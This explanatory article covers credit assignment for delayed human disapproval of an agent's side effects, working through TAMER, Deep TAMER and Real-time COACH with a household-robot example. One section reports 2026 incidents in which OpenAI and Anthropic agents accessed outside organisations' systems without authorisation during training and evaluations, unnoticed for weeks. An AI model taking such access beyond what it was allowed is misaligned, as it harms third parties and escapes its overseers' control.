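# Temporal credit assignment for delayed human disapproval of side effects

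## Why disapproval of a side effect arrives late

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's earlier actions caused a later outcome. A chess program that loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 22, but the loss alone doesn't identify that move. When the outcome is a person's disapproval, expressed by pressing a button, giving a low rating or writing a complaint, the learning algorithm has to work out what the person was objecting to. If the damage took twenty minutes or a day to come to light, the agent has taken hundreds or thousands of other actions in between.

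The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or the robot it controls, is the agent. At each step the agent is in some state (its situation, such as where it stands and what it is holding) and takes an action, which leads to another state. A trajectory is a sequence of these states and actions. An episode is one complete run of a task, after which the agent starts again. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

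In standard reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that scores each step, and the agent learns to get a high total score. In learning from approval, a person replaces or supplements the formula by watching the agent and signalling approval or disapproval. Disapproval here means any negative signal about the agent's behaviour, from a button press to a written complaint. The method's main attraction is that people can often recognise bad behaviour that they could not have described in advance. Its weakness is that a button press records little more than the time it was made, whereas a formula ties each score to a specific step. The training algorithm must therefore determine how much of the signal to assign to each earlier action, which is the credit assignment problem for human feedback.

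Negative side effects are unwanted effects of an agent's actions that its assigned objective does not mention. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes them to gaps in the agent's model of the world. One of its examples is a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles to save time and soaks pedestrians. Another is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. Both machines were doing their assigned jobs, perhaps optimally given the information they had.

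Designers cannot list every side effect beforehand. Some come to light only when a product reaches new surroundings. For example, one vacuum cleaner's tendency to catch the hair of a person lying on the floor emerged after the manufacturer had begun selling it in Asia. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough for a company to withdraw the product. User complaints are an obvious source of correction for these effects, but the same authors warn that such feedback is expensive to collect and may be biased, delayed or both.

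Even with better sensors, a robot would still need a person to tell it which effects are bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognising that it is bad. A robot may register the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that anybody minds. They add that when somebody else tells the agent that an effect is bad, it may be enough for the agent to observe the conditions that trigger the effect. So a robot that stains a floor does not strictly need to perceive the stain, but it does need to connect the owner's disapproval with what it was doing when it caused the stain, and the delay makes that connection hard.

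### Three delays between the action and the signal

In a hypothetical example, a household robot finishes mopping, leaves the wet mop on a wooden floor and goes on to other chores. After 20 minutes the water has left a mark in the wood. The owner sees the mark 3 minutes later, while the robot is opening the curtains, and half a second after that presses a button labelled "bad". If the robot takes one step every 1.5 seconds, the button press comes 1,200 + 180 + 0.5 = 1,380.5 seconds, or about 920 steps, after the robot left the mop on the floor.

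In a variant of the example, the owner goes out before the mark forms and finds it 24 hours after the robot put down the mop. By then the robot has finished one day's chores and started the next day's, so the owner's disapproval arrives in a later episode than the action that prompted it.

In both versions the interval has the same parts, though of very different lengths:

| Delay | Begins when | Ends when | Mark found the same day | Mark found the next day |
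|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance delay | the robot leaves the mop | the mark is there to see | 20 minutes (800 steps) | 20 minutes |
| Noticing delay | the mark is there to see | the owner sees it | 3 minutes (120 steps) | 23 hours 40 minutes |
| Response delay | the owner sees it | the signal reaches the robot | 0.5 seconds (a third of a step) | 0.5 seconds |

Human reaction time limits only the response delay. Once the owner has seen the mark, they just have to judge it and press the button. This takes a fraction of a second for someone already holding the button, or a few seconds for someone who hesitates. A written complaint takes longer, so the limit applies to buttons and similar devices. An experimenter can measure the response delay with a stopwatch and expect similar results from day to day.

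The appearance delay depends on how fast water soaks into wood, not on how quickly a person reacts. It varies widely between side effects. A dropped glass breaks at once, while a houseplant that the robot has stopped watering may take two weeks to wilt.

The noticing delay comes before reaction time, because an owner who is in another room or out of the house has no stimulus to react to yet. The length of the noticing delay depends on where people are and what they look at. The agent's behaviour can also affect it. In the same-day version, the robot may well have ended the delay by letting daylight fall on the floor.

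Methods for learning from human signals have tended to treat lateness as a matter of reaction time. TAMER, a well-known framework for training agents by approval and disapproval, is based on the assumption that a signal concerns roughly the last second of behaviour. This is a sensible way to correct for the response delay. In the mop example, however, even a perfect correction would move the blame back only half a second, to when the owner saw the mark and the robot was opening the curtains. The response delay is less than 0.05 per cent of the whole interval, so estimating it more accurately would barely help.

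The next-day version is harder mainly because learning algorithms commonly treat episodes as separate. When a run ends, the agent starts again with an empty record of its recent actions. By the time the owner's signal arrives, such an algorithm has no record of the mop, so it can't assign blame to it, however widely it spreads blame over the actions still on record. The larger number of steps matters much less. If the robot had worked without a break, about 57,600 steps would separate the mop from the button, and a method could conceivably reach back that far.

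Delay causes another problem, even if the algorithm eventually gets the attribution right. The agent keeps following the policy that caused the damage until the disapproval arrives. In the next-day version, the robot may have put a wet mop down on the same boards a second time before the owner sees the first mark. Some side effects are also what Saisubramanian and colleagues call irreversible, or reversible only with outside help. A marked floor probably needs outside help, since a person can sand and refinish it but the robot very likely can't. Late disapproval can then protect only the floors that the robot hasn't mopped yet.

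### How long noticing takes with real agents

Twenty-three minutes is a short delay, and researchers expected much longer ones before there was much evidence about them. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued that people should anticipate the harms of agents instead of waiting to react to them. They described a system as more agentic the less exactly people specify how it should reach a goal, the more directly it acts on the world, the more it behaves as if pursuing an objective, and the further ahead it plans. Their list of expected harms included "systemic and delayed effects". Two of the four characteristics bear fairly directly on delay. When a system acts without a person in between, no one is positioned to see each action as it happens, and when it plans far ahead, the results of its choices may not appear until much later.

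Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Visibility into AI Agents* that people might need to pay attention for a long time just to notice delayed and diffuse impacts. Their example is an agent with the standing goal of finding and hiring the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens applications, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decisions and then analyses how the recruits perform. If its choices are biased, the bias may be deeply entrenched before anybody identifies it, and the worst consequences may become apparent only to somebody who compares many companies using such agents.

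The hiring example involves both of the longer delays. A pattern of biased hiring does not exist until there have been enough hires, so the appearance delay may run to months. The noticing delay can then continue more or less indefinitely, because no single manager sees enough cases. An impact is diffuse, roughly, when it is hard to observe in any one case and shows up mainly in the aggregate. The diffuse impact makes the hiring agent a harder problem than the mop, where a single cause leaves a single mark that one person sees. If a regulator objected to the hiring agent after two years, the problem might not be traceable to any individual decision.

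Chan and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that an agent working without a person in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. This matters for credit assignment because a faster agent takes more actions during the same delay. If the household robot took ten steps a second instead of one every second and a half, the same 23 minutes would hold about 13,800 steps. The remedies they assessed include real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can shorten the delay before someone notices the damage. A log doesn't shorten it, but it records the action, so whoever eventually notices the damage has something to trace it to.

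In 2026 two AI developers disclosed incidents for which the dates of the act, discovery and disclosure are known at least approximately. In the first, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the access in June, during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it between four and five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

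OpenAI identified the incident in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, according to the company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The parliamentary documents show that its security team had written it up by 12 August, about eight weeks after the act. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, a date also given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and staff at the agency concerned found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister disclosed the breach to the public on 23 September, 97 days after the act, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

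Anthropic made the other disclosure on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and dates the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents therefore went undiscovered for between twelve and sixteen weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not detected the activity themselves.

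Hardly any of this time was appearance delay. Both companies found the incidents by reviewing earlier runs, so the evidence was presumably there from the time of the runs or soon after. This is clearest for Anthropic, which needed only about a day of searching to find what had been in its transcripts for around three months. Later events, rather than anything about the actions themselves, determined when the searches began. OpenAI started its review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, in July, and Anthropic started after OpenAI disclosed that break-in. If the break-in had happened in October, the noticing delays might well have been months longer, so it is hard to see how a designer could have chosen a sensible probability distribution for them in advance.

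The four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email to the Australian government are loosely comparable to a response delay. They suggest that even this delay can exceed human reaction time when an organisation has to respond instead of a person with a button. The comparison with the mop applies only to timing, since these were the reactions of companies and public bodies, and the dates don't imply that anyone used those reactions as training signals for the models.

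Two disclosures are also far too few to establish a typical noticing delay. They became public because they were serious, and small side effects in a home or office may follow a different pattern. A collection of known cases will also tend to leave out the longest delays, because it can't include side effects that nobody has discovered yet.

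## How TAMER matches a signal to recent actions

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) suits a much simpler situation than a breach that nobody finds for eight weeks. One person watches one agent on a screen and presses one key when it does well and another when it does badly. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the method, including a procedure for working out which recent actions a key press refers to. In the paper, "reinforcement" means the person's signal, so disapproval is negative reinforcement.

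### What the method assumes about the trainer

TAMER rests on two premises. The first is that people evaluating behaviour already consider its long-term effects, so their signal contains their full judgement of it. The second is that the signal is delayed only by the time they need to form and communicate that judgement. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) states these premises most plainly, describing the signal as "a trivially delayed, full judgment on the desirability of behavior".

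In the mop example, these premises would remove the two longer delays. An owner who looks ahead can object to a wet mop on bare wood before any mark exists, so the appearance delay doesn't matter. If the owner is also watching when the robot puts the mop down, there is no noticing delay, and only the half-second response delay remains. TAMER can therefore deal with a side effect however long it takes to appear, provided that a knowledgeable person sees the action that will cause it. It can't help if the owner is in another room or doesn't know that water marks wood.

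Knox and Stone tested the method on two games, including Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and loses when the pile reaches the top. A badly placed piece may leave a gap that causes trouble only many pieces later, but someone who knows the game can see at once that the gap is bad. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer with this foresight removes the usual credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning, leaving the easier problem of assigning credit within a short period just before the signal.

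### Why learning becomes regression

TAMER treats each signal as a label on a recent state and action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning has to work back through the whole history to explain a low score. Learning then means fitting a function to labelled examples, which is called supervised learning, or regression when the label is a number. Each example consists of a state s, an action a and a number such as +1 or −1. The program uses these examples to build a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. The hat marks it as an estimate of H, the trainer's real standard, which the program cannot observe directly.

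To choose an action, the agent computes Ĥ for every action available in its current state and takes the one with the highest prediction. The agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the predicted immediate signal and ignores later ones. In reinforcement learning terms, its discount factor (the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step it lies in the future) is 0. TAMER assumes that the trainer's signal already reflects an action's long-term effects, including delayed harm, so the agent doesn't need to add up future signals. The drawback is that the agent has no foresight beyond the trainer's. VI-TAMER, a later variant that does plan ahead, still uses TAMER's credit assignment to learn its model.

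The agent makes the same choices with Ĥ as it would with H if both rank the actions in each state in the same order, even if the values Ĥ predicts are wrong. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, although they had not tested this. They therefore recommended learning methods that can update the model after each signal and keep up with changing standards.

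A TAMER agent usually doesn't need to try actions at random either. If a trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted signal eventually falls below that of some alternative, and the agent switches. Knox and Stone note that this isn't sufficient if the trainer is unaware of some actions or cannot evaluate them. Unforeseen side effects seem to be such a case. If nobody disapproves when the robot leaves the mop on the floor, the robot has no reason to try leaving it in the bucket.

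### How the algorithm divides a signal between steps

When an agent acts once every few seconds, a person's signal fairly clearly belongs to the latest action. But when it acts several times per second, the person can't respond to one action before the next begins, so TAMER has to divide the signal among recent actions.

Knox and Stone divide credit among recent steps using a delay density f, an assumed probability distribution of the time between an action and the signal about it. They assume each signal is aimed at exactly one state and action, and define a step's credit as the probability that the step was the target. They concede that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, but think the effects are probably small because the method spreads credit over neighbouring steps.

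Suppose that a signal arrives now, and number the steps backwards from the present, so that step 1 is the latest. Step i began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago, with t₀ = 0. Its credit is the area under f between those two times:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credits of all n steps under consideration must add up to 1:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = 1

Because of this second condition, the algorithm always divides the whole signal among the recent steps on its list. This matters for late disapproval because it leaves no share for the possibility that the person is objecting to something older.

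The designer chooses f before training starts. In the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone set it to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, reasoning that people cannot respond faster, and cited the psychologist W. E. Hockley's measurements of response times in visual search tasks. The rest of the curve is up to the designer. One of Knox and Stone's illustrations is a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off. For Mountain Car, their second test game, they used a flat (uniform) distribution between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The function f determines the credit window, the stretch of time before a signal within which actions can receive a share of it.

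The algorithm works with features, which are numbers that describe a state and action, such as the position and speed of a car. Its model is linear, so it predicts the signal by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. At every step, the program runs through the following loop:

1. It reads the clock and collects any signals given since the previous step, as a single number h. If h is zero, it goes straight to item 5, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training.
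2. For each step on its list of recent steps, it computes the credit and multiplies the step's features by it. It then adds the results together to get a single set of credit-weighted features.
3. It applies the current weights to these combined features to get a predicted signal, and subtracts the prediction from h to get the error.
4. It changes each weight by the step size × the error × the matching credit-weighted feature. The step size is a small number that limits how far one signal can move the model.
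5. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.
6. It adds the features of that action to the list, prunes steps that are now so old that their probability of being the target is near zero, and waits for the next step.

TAMER assigns blame in items 2 to 4. A step with a large credit makes up more of the combined features, so the weights for its features change more. A step with zero credit contributes nothing, and its predicted signal can change only if it shares features with a step that received credit.

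This loop never revises f. Even if a trainer always takes two seconds to respond, the program keeps attributing the disapproval to whatever the agent was doing within the original window.

### The same calculation for a car and a mop

In Mountain Car, a simulated car starts between two steep hills and has to go back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. It acts about every 150 milliseconds. A uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is 0.4 seconds wide, so its height is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 per second, and a step's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it overlaps with the window. For a signal that arrives exactly at the end of a step, the credits are:

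| Step, counting back | Time before the signal | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step gets nothing, because the trainer couldn't have seen it and pressed the key in time.

Suppose the signal is −1, the step size is 0.1, all weights are zero, and each step has a single feature of its own with the value 1. The model predicts 0, so the error is −1, and the weights for steps 2, 3 and 4 fall by 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375. If the trainer was objecting to step 3, the update has wrongly lowered the other two weights. This is unlikely to do much harm in Mountain Car, since the car is in almost the same place 150 milliseconds later and is often still accelerating in the same direction. If steps 2 to 4 had identical features,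 their shared weight would fall by the full 0.1, as it would if the algorithm had known which step the trainer meant.

The mop example uses the slightly wider window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that Knox and colleagues used in 2013 with a physical robot called Nexi. If the owner's signal arrives at the end of a 1.5-second step in which the robot was opening the curtains, the whole window before the signal fits inside that step, so the step receives a credit of 1.

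The robot finished putting down the mop 1,380.5 seconds before the signal. The credit for that step is the area under f between 1,380.5 and 1,382 seconds, which is zero because f is zero there. Pressing the button ten times would still give that step no credit, and would assign ten signals' worth of blame to whatever the robot had been doing within the last second.

A density whose tail never reaches zero would still give the mop step almost no credit. The gamma distribution in the 2009 paper has parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If these are its shape and its scale in seconds, the average delay is 0.56 seconds and the mop step's credit would be less than 10⁻²¹⁰⁰. Standard computer arithmetic would round that to zero, even if the program had not already pruned the step.

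### Adding several signals into one label

Knox's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Human-Generated Reward* (2012), contains a later version of the algorithm under the name "delay-weighted aggregate reward". The credit integral is the same, but the program uses it differently. In 2009 each signal led directly to one update on a blend of recent steps. In the later version, each step gets its own label, and every signal whose window reaches the step adds something to that label. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the label as a sum over signals. If the j-th signal has the value hⱼ and gives the step a credit of cⱼ, then:

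label = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …

For example, suppose a Mountain Car trainer presses the disapproval key twice, once at the end of a step and again at the end of the next. The five steps up to the second press, from latest to earliest, get labels of 0, −0.25, −0.625, −0.75 and −0.375, which add up to −2. Each press counts as −1, but the labels can take many fractional values, and a trainer can express strong disapproval by pressing faster. In experiments with this version, Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, told participants that the rate of feedback determined its strength.

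The delay density is still the main thing a designer has to set. The 2014 paper used a uniform density between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds for a grid world, a simple navigation task with a new step about every 0.8 seconds. This allows slightly faster responses than the 2009 paper did. The 2013 paper also sets two parameters that it calls minor, εₚ = 1 and c_min = 0.5, without explaining what they do.

Another choice is when to update the model. In the grid world, the program updated it at every step, whether or not the trainer had given a signal. When Knox and Stone reanalysed recorded Mountain Car sessions for the same paper, they updated the models only when there had been a signal. This difference could matter for side effects because, if the program updates at every step, a step without feedback presumably enters the training data with a label of zero, the label for neutral behaviour. The owner's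 silence while the robot puts down the mop would then count as weak evidence that leaving it there is acceptable, whereas a program that updates only after signals would not learn from the silence.

In either case, a step's label is final once the step leaves the credit window, because no later signal can add to it. With a 0.8-second window, the label for leaving the mop is final less than a second after the robot lets go of it, almost 23 minutes before the owner presses the button.

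### What the 2009 experiments showed

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people who trained Tetris agents and nineteen who trained Mountain Car agents. The trainers watched the agent on a computer screen and used two keys to signal approval and disapproval. They heard instructions but were not told about the agent's features or learning algorithm. The agents did not receive the game's score. The experimenters used it to measure how well the training had worked and told the trainers to aim for a high score.

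A Tetris action was the final placement of a piece, and there was less than one per second, so trainers could easily respond to individual actions. The program did without the credit calculation and applied each signal to the latest placement. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for other learning methods:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
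|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR, a form of relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the alternatives but finished far below the best of them. The count of three games also excludes practice, since each trainer had already trained two other agents. A year later, Knox and Stone's short paper for a live demonstration, *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, reported that an improved agent did "anecdotally five to ten times" better, which would still leave it well short of the strongest methods.

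Knox and Stone tested the credit calculation on Mountain Car because the car acted too fast for anyone to label single actions. Each person trained three agents for 20 episodes each, and Knox and Stone left the first agent out of the analysis as practice. They compared the rest with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the game's score. They tuned one copy of Sarsa(λ) to do as well as possible over the first 3 episodes and another over 20.

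On average, TAMER agents reached the hilltop faster than the first copy throughout. They beat the second copy for five episodes, then did about as well as it. Over the whole run, they used fewer steps than either copy. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both copies, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the copy tuned for 20 episodes. Computer science training didn't seem to matter, as the four people without it did at least as well as the other fifteen.

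These results are fair evidence that a fixed window works when the trainer watches closely and understands the task. The car sometimes has to move away from its goal to gain momentum, and a trainer who understands this can approve of the move long before the car reaches the goal. The experiments therefore depended on the trainer's foresight and attention, and didn't test what happens when either is missing. Knox and Stone list as future work tasks in which the trainer cannot evaluate behaviour within a small time window, for instance because "the behavior is hidden at times or the results of the behavior are delayed". Hidden behaviour corresponds to the noticing delay, and delayed results to the appearance delay.

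Trainers' attention also fades in practice. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they thought they couldn't make the agent any better. Li and colleagues report that trainers in several TAMER studies likewise gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards. Stopping is reasonable when the only aim is a good score in a game. But the owner of a household robot would probably stop watching once it seemed competent, and a side effect that nobody had seen during training could then go unnoticed for some time.

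### Deep TAMER and a four-second window

The linear models of 2009 needed hand-chosen features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced them with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from raw images of a video game. They kept the premise that a signal concerns recent behaviour and the myopic choice of action. They also kept the delay density, but used it in another way. Each time the program matches a signal h with a step, the step contributes this amount to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

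loss = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

The weight w is the same integral as before, the area under f over the time the step occupied. It is zero if the signal came before the step, and negligible or zero if the signal came long afterwards.

The change affects what the model ends up predicting. Take the four Mountain Car steps from earlier, with a single signal of −1, all predictions starting at zero and no features in common between steps. If each version of the method trained on that one signal until its predictions stopped changing, the results would be as follows:

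| Step, counting back | Credit or weight | 2009 algorithm | Aggregate label | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.73 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −1.09 | −0.375 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −1.09 | −0.375 | −1 |
| Any earlier step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2009 algorithm only requires the credit-weighted total of the predictions to equal −1. The aggregate version gives each step a label in proportion to its credit. With the weighted loss, every step in the window has the full −1 as its target. A small weight slows learning and makes the signal count for less where it conflicts with others, but it doesn't reduce the target. A blameless step in the window therefore needs other signals to correct its prediction. The three versions differ only inside the window, and earlier steps stay at zero in all of them.

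Warnell and colleagues used a uniform density between 0.2 and 4 seconds. They note that many other distributions are possible and give no particular reason for this one. It reaches five times as far back as the widest window in the TAMER papers described above:

| Study and task | Length of a step | Window before the signal | Steps that can share a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, Mountain Car | 0.15 s | 0.2 to 0.6 s | 3 or 4 |
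| Knox and colleagues, the robot Nexi | 1.5 or 2.5 s | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 1 or 2 |
| Knox and Stone, grid world | 0.8 s | 0.15 to 0.4 s | 1 or 2 |
| Warnell and colleagues, Atari Bowling | 0.05 s | 0.2 to 4 s | 76 or 77 |

The experimenters tested the method on the Atari game Bowling, at about 20 frames per second. The state was the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. Before any human training, they used screens from random play to train part of the network to compress these images to 100 numbers, so people's feedback only had to train a small network on top. Nine people then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and trained an agent for 15 minutes. Five others did the same with the original TAMER.

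After 7 minutes, the average Deep TAMER agent scored higher than the trainers did when they played the game themselves, and after 15 minutes it scored higher than a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Neither the original TAMER nor two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, learned anything useful in the same 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues attribute the original TAMER's failure to its linear model, which probably couldn't handle raw images. They report no runs with a shorter or longer window, so the experiment doesn't show whether four seconds was a good choice.

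Deep TAMER also stores every signal from the session, typically about 1,000, in a feedback replay buffer and retrains on samples from it every 10 steps. Trainers gave a signal only about once every 25 steps, so the network learned from each one many times. The buffer doesn't help with late signals, though, because it stores each signal only with the steps that fell inside its window. The program leaves out steps with a weight of zero to save time, since they would produce no update.

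If the household robot used Deep TAMER, it would therefore store the owner's disapproval in its buffer with the last few seconds of opening the curtains. The mop step happened about 345 times further back than the window reaches, so Deep TAMER would never pair it with the disapproval, however often it retrained on its stored data.

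## Wider windows and fading traces

The obvious repair is to widen the credit window, for example by replacing TAMER's delay density with a uniform one covering the last 30 minutes. At 1.5 seconds a step, that window holds 1,200 steps, including the one in which the robot left the mop on the floor. Each step gets a credit of 1/1200, or about 0.08 per cent, so the mop step gets no more than steps in which the robot was opening the curtains or standing still.

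The effect on the agent depends on the version of the method. In the 2009 algorithm, with a step size of 0.1, a signal of −1 lowers the weight for the mop step by 0.1 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.00008. With aggregate labels, the step's label is about −0.0008. The effect would be more drastic in Deep TAMER, because all 1,200 steps would have the full −1 as their target, and repeated training on the stored signal would lower the predictions for everything the robot had done in the half-hour.

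None of these versions singles out the mop. A larger step size would increase the blame for every step by the same factor. Common activities can get more blame than the real cause. If the robot spent 300 of the 1,200 steps washing up, and those steps share a feature, that feature's weight gets a quarter of the blame, 300 times as much as the weight for the mop.

Such a long window would also depart from normal practice. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a trainer who watches the agent and gives "instant feedback" on its decisions. With a trainer like that, a half-hour window would only make it less clear which decision the feedback was about.

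### Eligibility traces and Real-time COACH

A uniform window gives a step from 29 minutes ago the same credit as one from 2 seconds ago, and gives nothing to a step from 31 minutes ago. An eligibility trace has no such cut-off. It is a running record of past actions whose weight shrinks by a fixed factor, λ (lambda), at each step. An action enters the trace with a weight of 1, and k steps later its weight is λᵏ. If the agent runs for long enough, the weights of all its past actions add up to

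1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

so an action k steps back has a share of (1 − λ) × λᵏ.

Traces also use little memory. A program with a 30-minute window has to store 30 minutes of steps, but with a trace it stores one number for each adjustable parameter of the policy. At every step it multiplies those numbers by λ and adds the newest action's contribution.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used traces in Real-time COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). They designed the algorithm for trainers whose signals depend on how the agent currently behaves. It adjusts the policy directly instead of modeling the trainer's signals as TAMER does. Approval makes recent actions more likely, and disapproval makes them less likely. The policy π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and it has parameters θ.

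The program corrects for reaction time with a fixed delay of d steps: a signal that arrives now applies to what the agent was doing d steps ago, and the trace spreads it over the actions before that. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that a trainer may sometimes want to comment on the last moment and sometimes on a longer stretch. Their program therefore keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses between them, either explicitly or by choosing a particular signal. Each step goes as follows:

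1. The agent picks an action according to its policy and observes the new state.
2. The program adds up any signals since the previous step to get a number f, and notes which trace the trainer has chosen.
3. It updates every trace e, using the state and action from d steps ago: e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)
4. It changes the parameters using the chosen trace and a small learning rate α: θ ← θ + α × f × e

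The gradient, ∇π(s, a), lists how much the probability of that action would change with a small change in each parameter. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient makes the action more likely, and moving it the opposite way makes the action less likely. The agent takes more probable actions more often, so it would also adjust them more often. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for this. When f is zero, the parameters don't change, but the traces still fade and take in new actions.

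Unlike TAMER's credits, the weights in a trace don't have to add up to 1. The newest action in the trace always gets the full signal, however slowly the trace fades. A trace that fades slowly therefore spreads blame over more actions and applies more blame in total than one that fades quickly.

### What the TurtleBot learned

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose between driving forward, driving backward, turning one way or the other, and doing nothing. The trainer used a games controller to send +1, +4 or −1. The delay d was 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, and there were two traces:

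| | Fast trace, λ = 0.95 | Slow trace, λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that used it | +1 and −1 | +4 only |
| Time for a weight to halve | 0.45 seconds | 3.8 minutes |
| Sum of all weights | 20 | 10,000 |
| Weight left after 23 minutes | about 10⁻⁹³² | about 0.015 |
| Share of the total after 23 minutes | effectively zero | about 1.5 millionths |

Only praise could use the slow trace, so disapproval was limited to the fast one. The fast trace's weights add up to the equivalent of 20 full steps, or 0.66 seconds, which is similar to the length of TAMER's window. If the TurtleBot had left a wet mop on the floor, pressing the −1 button 23 minutes later would not have made it less likely to do so again.

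A designer could easily add a −4 button that used the slow trace. After 23 minutes, that trace would still hold about 1.5 per cent of the action's original weight. But the robot would have taken almost 42,000 later actions, each with a larger weight. If the actions differ only in weight, the mop's share of the total would be about 1.5 millionths.

The same trace would work better for the household robot because λ applies per step, not per second, and the robot's steps last 1.5 seconds. After 920 steps, the mop still has 91 per cent of its original weight under the slow trace. But the weights across all steps total 10,000, so the mop's share is only 0.009 per cent, about a ninth of its share under the 30-minute window.

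Choosing λ to suit the delay has limited benefit. The share (1 − λ) × λᵏ is largest when λ = k ÷ (k + 1), and is then roughly 0.37 ÷ k. For the mop, k is 920 and the best possible share is 0.04 per cent, half of what the uniform window gave it. The latest step would get 2.7 times as much as the mop, because a trace always gives more credit to more recent actions.

The trainer, who was one of the researchers, taught the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes including the time spent checking that it worked. Three were fairly simple:

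- approaching a pink ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far
- following the ball

The other two combined simpler behaviours. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and in the other it had to drive to the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues also trained the robot with TAMER, using a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It learned the three simple behaviours but neither combined one.

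Only one of those two failures clearly involves the window. In the back-and-forth task, the TAMER agent forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this to TAMER's use of signals as target values, which lets a weak reward lower a prediction that many earlier rewards had raised.

To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then led it to the cylinder with the ball, and finally pressed +4 to reinforce the whole sequence. MacGlashan and colleagues expected TAMER to fail on this task because it cannot reinforce a long history of actions.

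This success is the study's best evidence for long traces, but it provides little evidence of how they handle late disapproval. An action on the slow trace loses only about 30 per cent of its weight in two minutes, so the +4 press must have rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the session. That presumably worked because the trainer had just led the robot through the right behaviour from start to finish. A long trace does no harm when most of the actions in it deserve the same signal, but in the mop example only one step out of about 920 deserves the blame.

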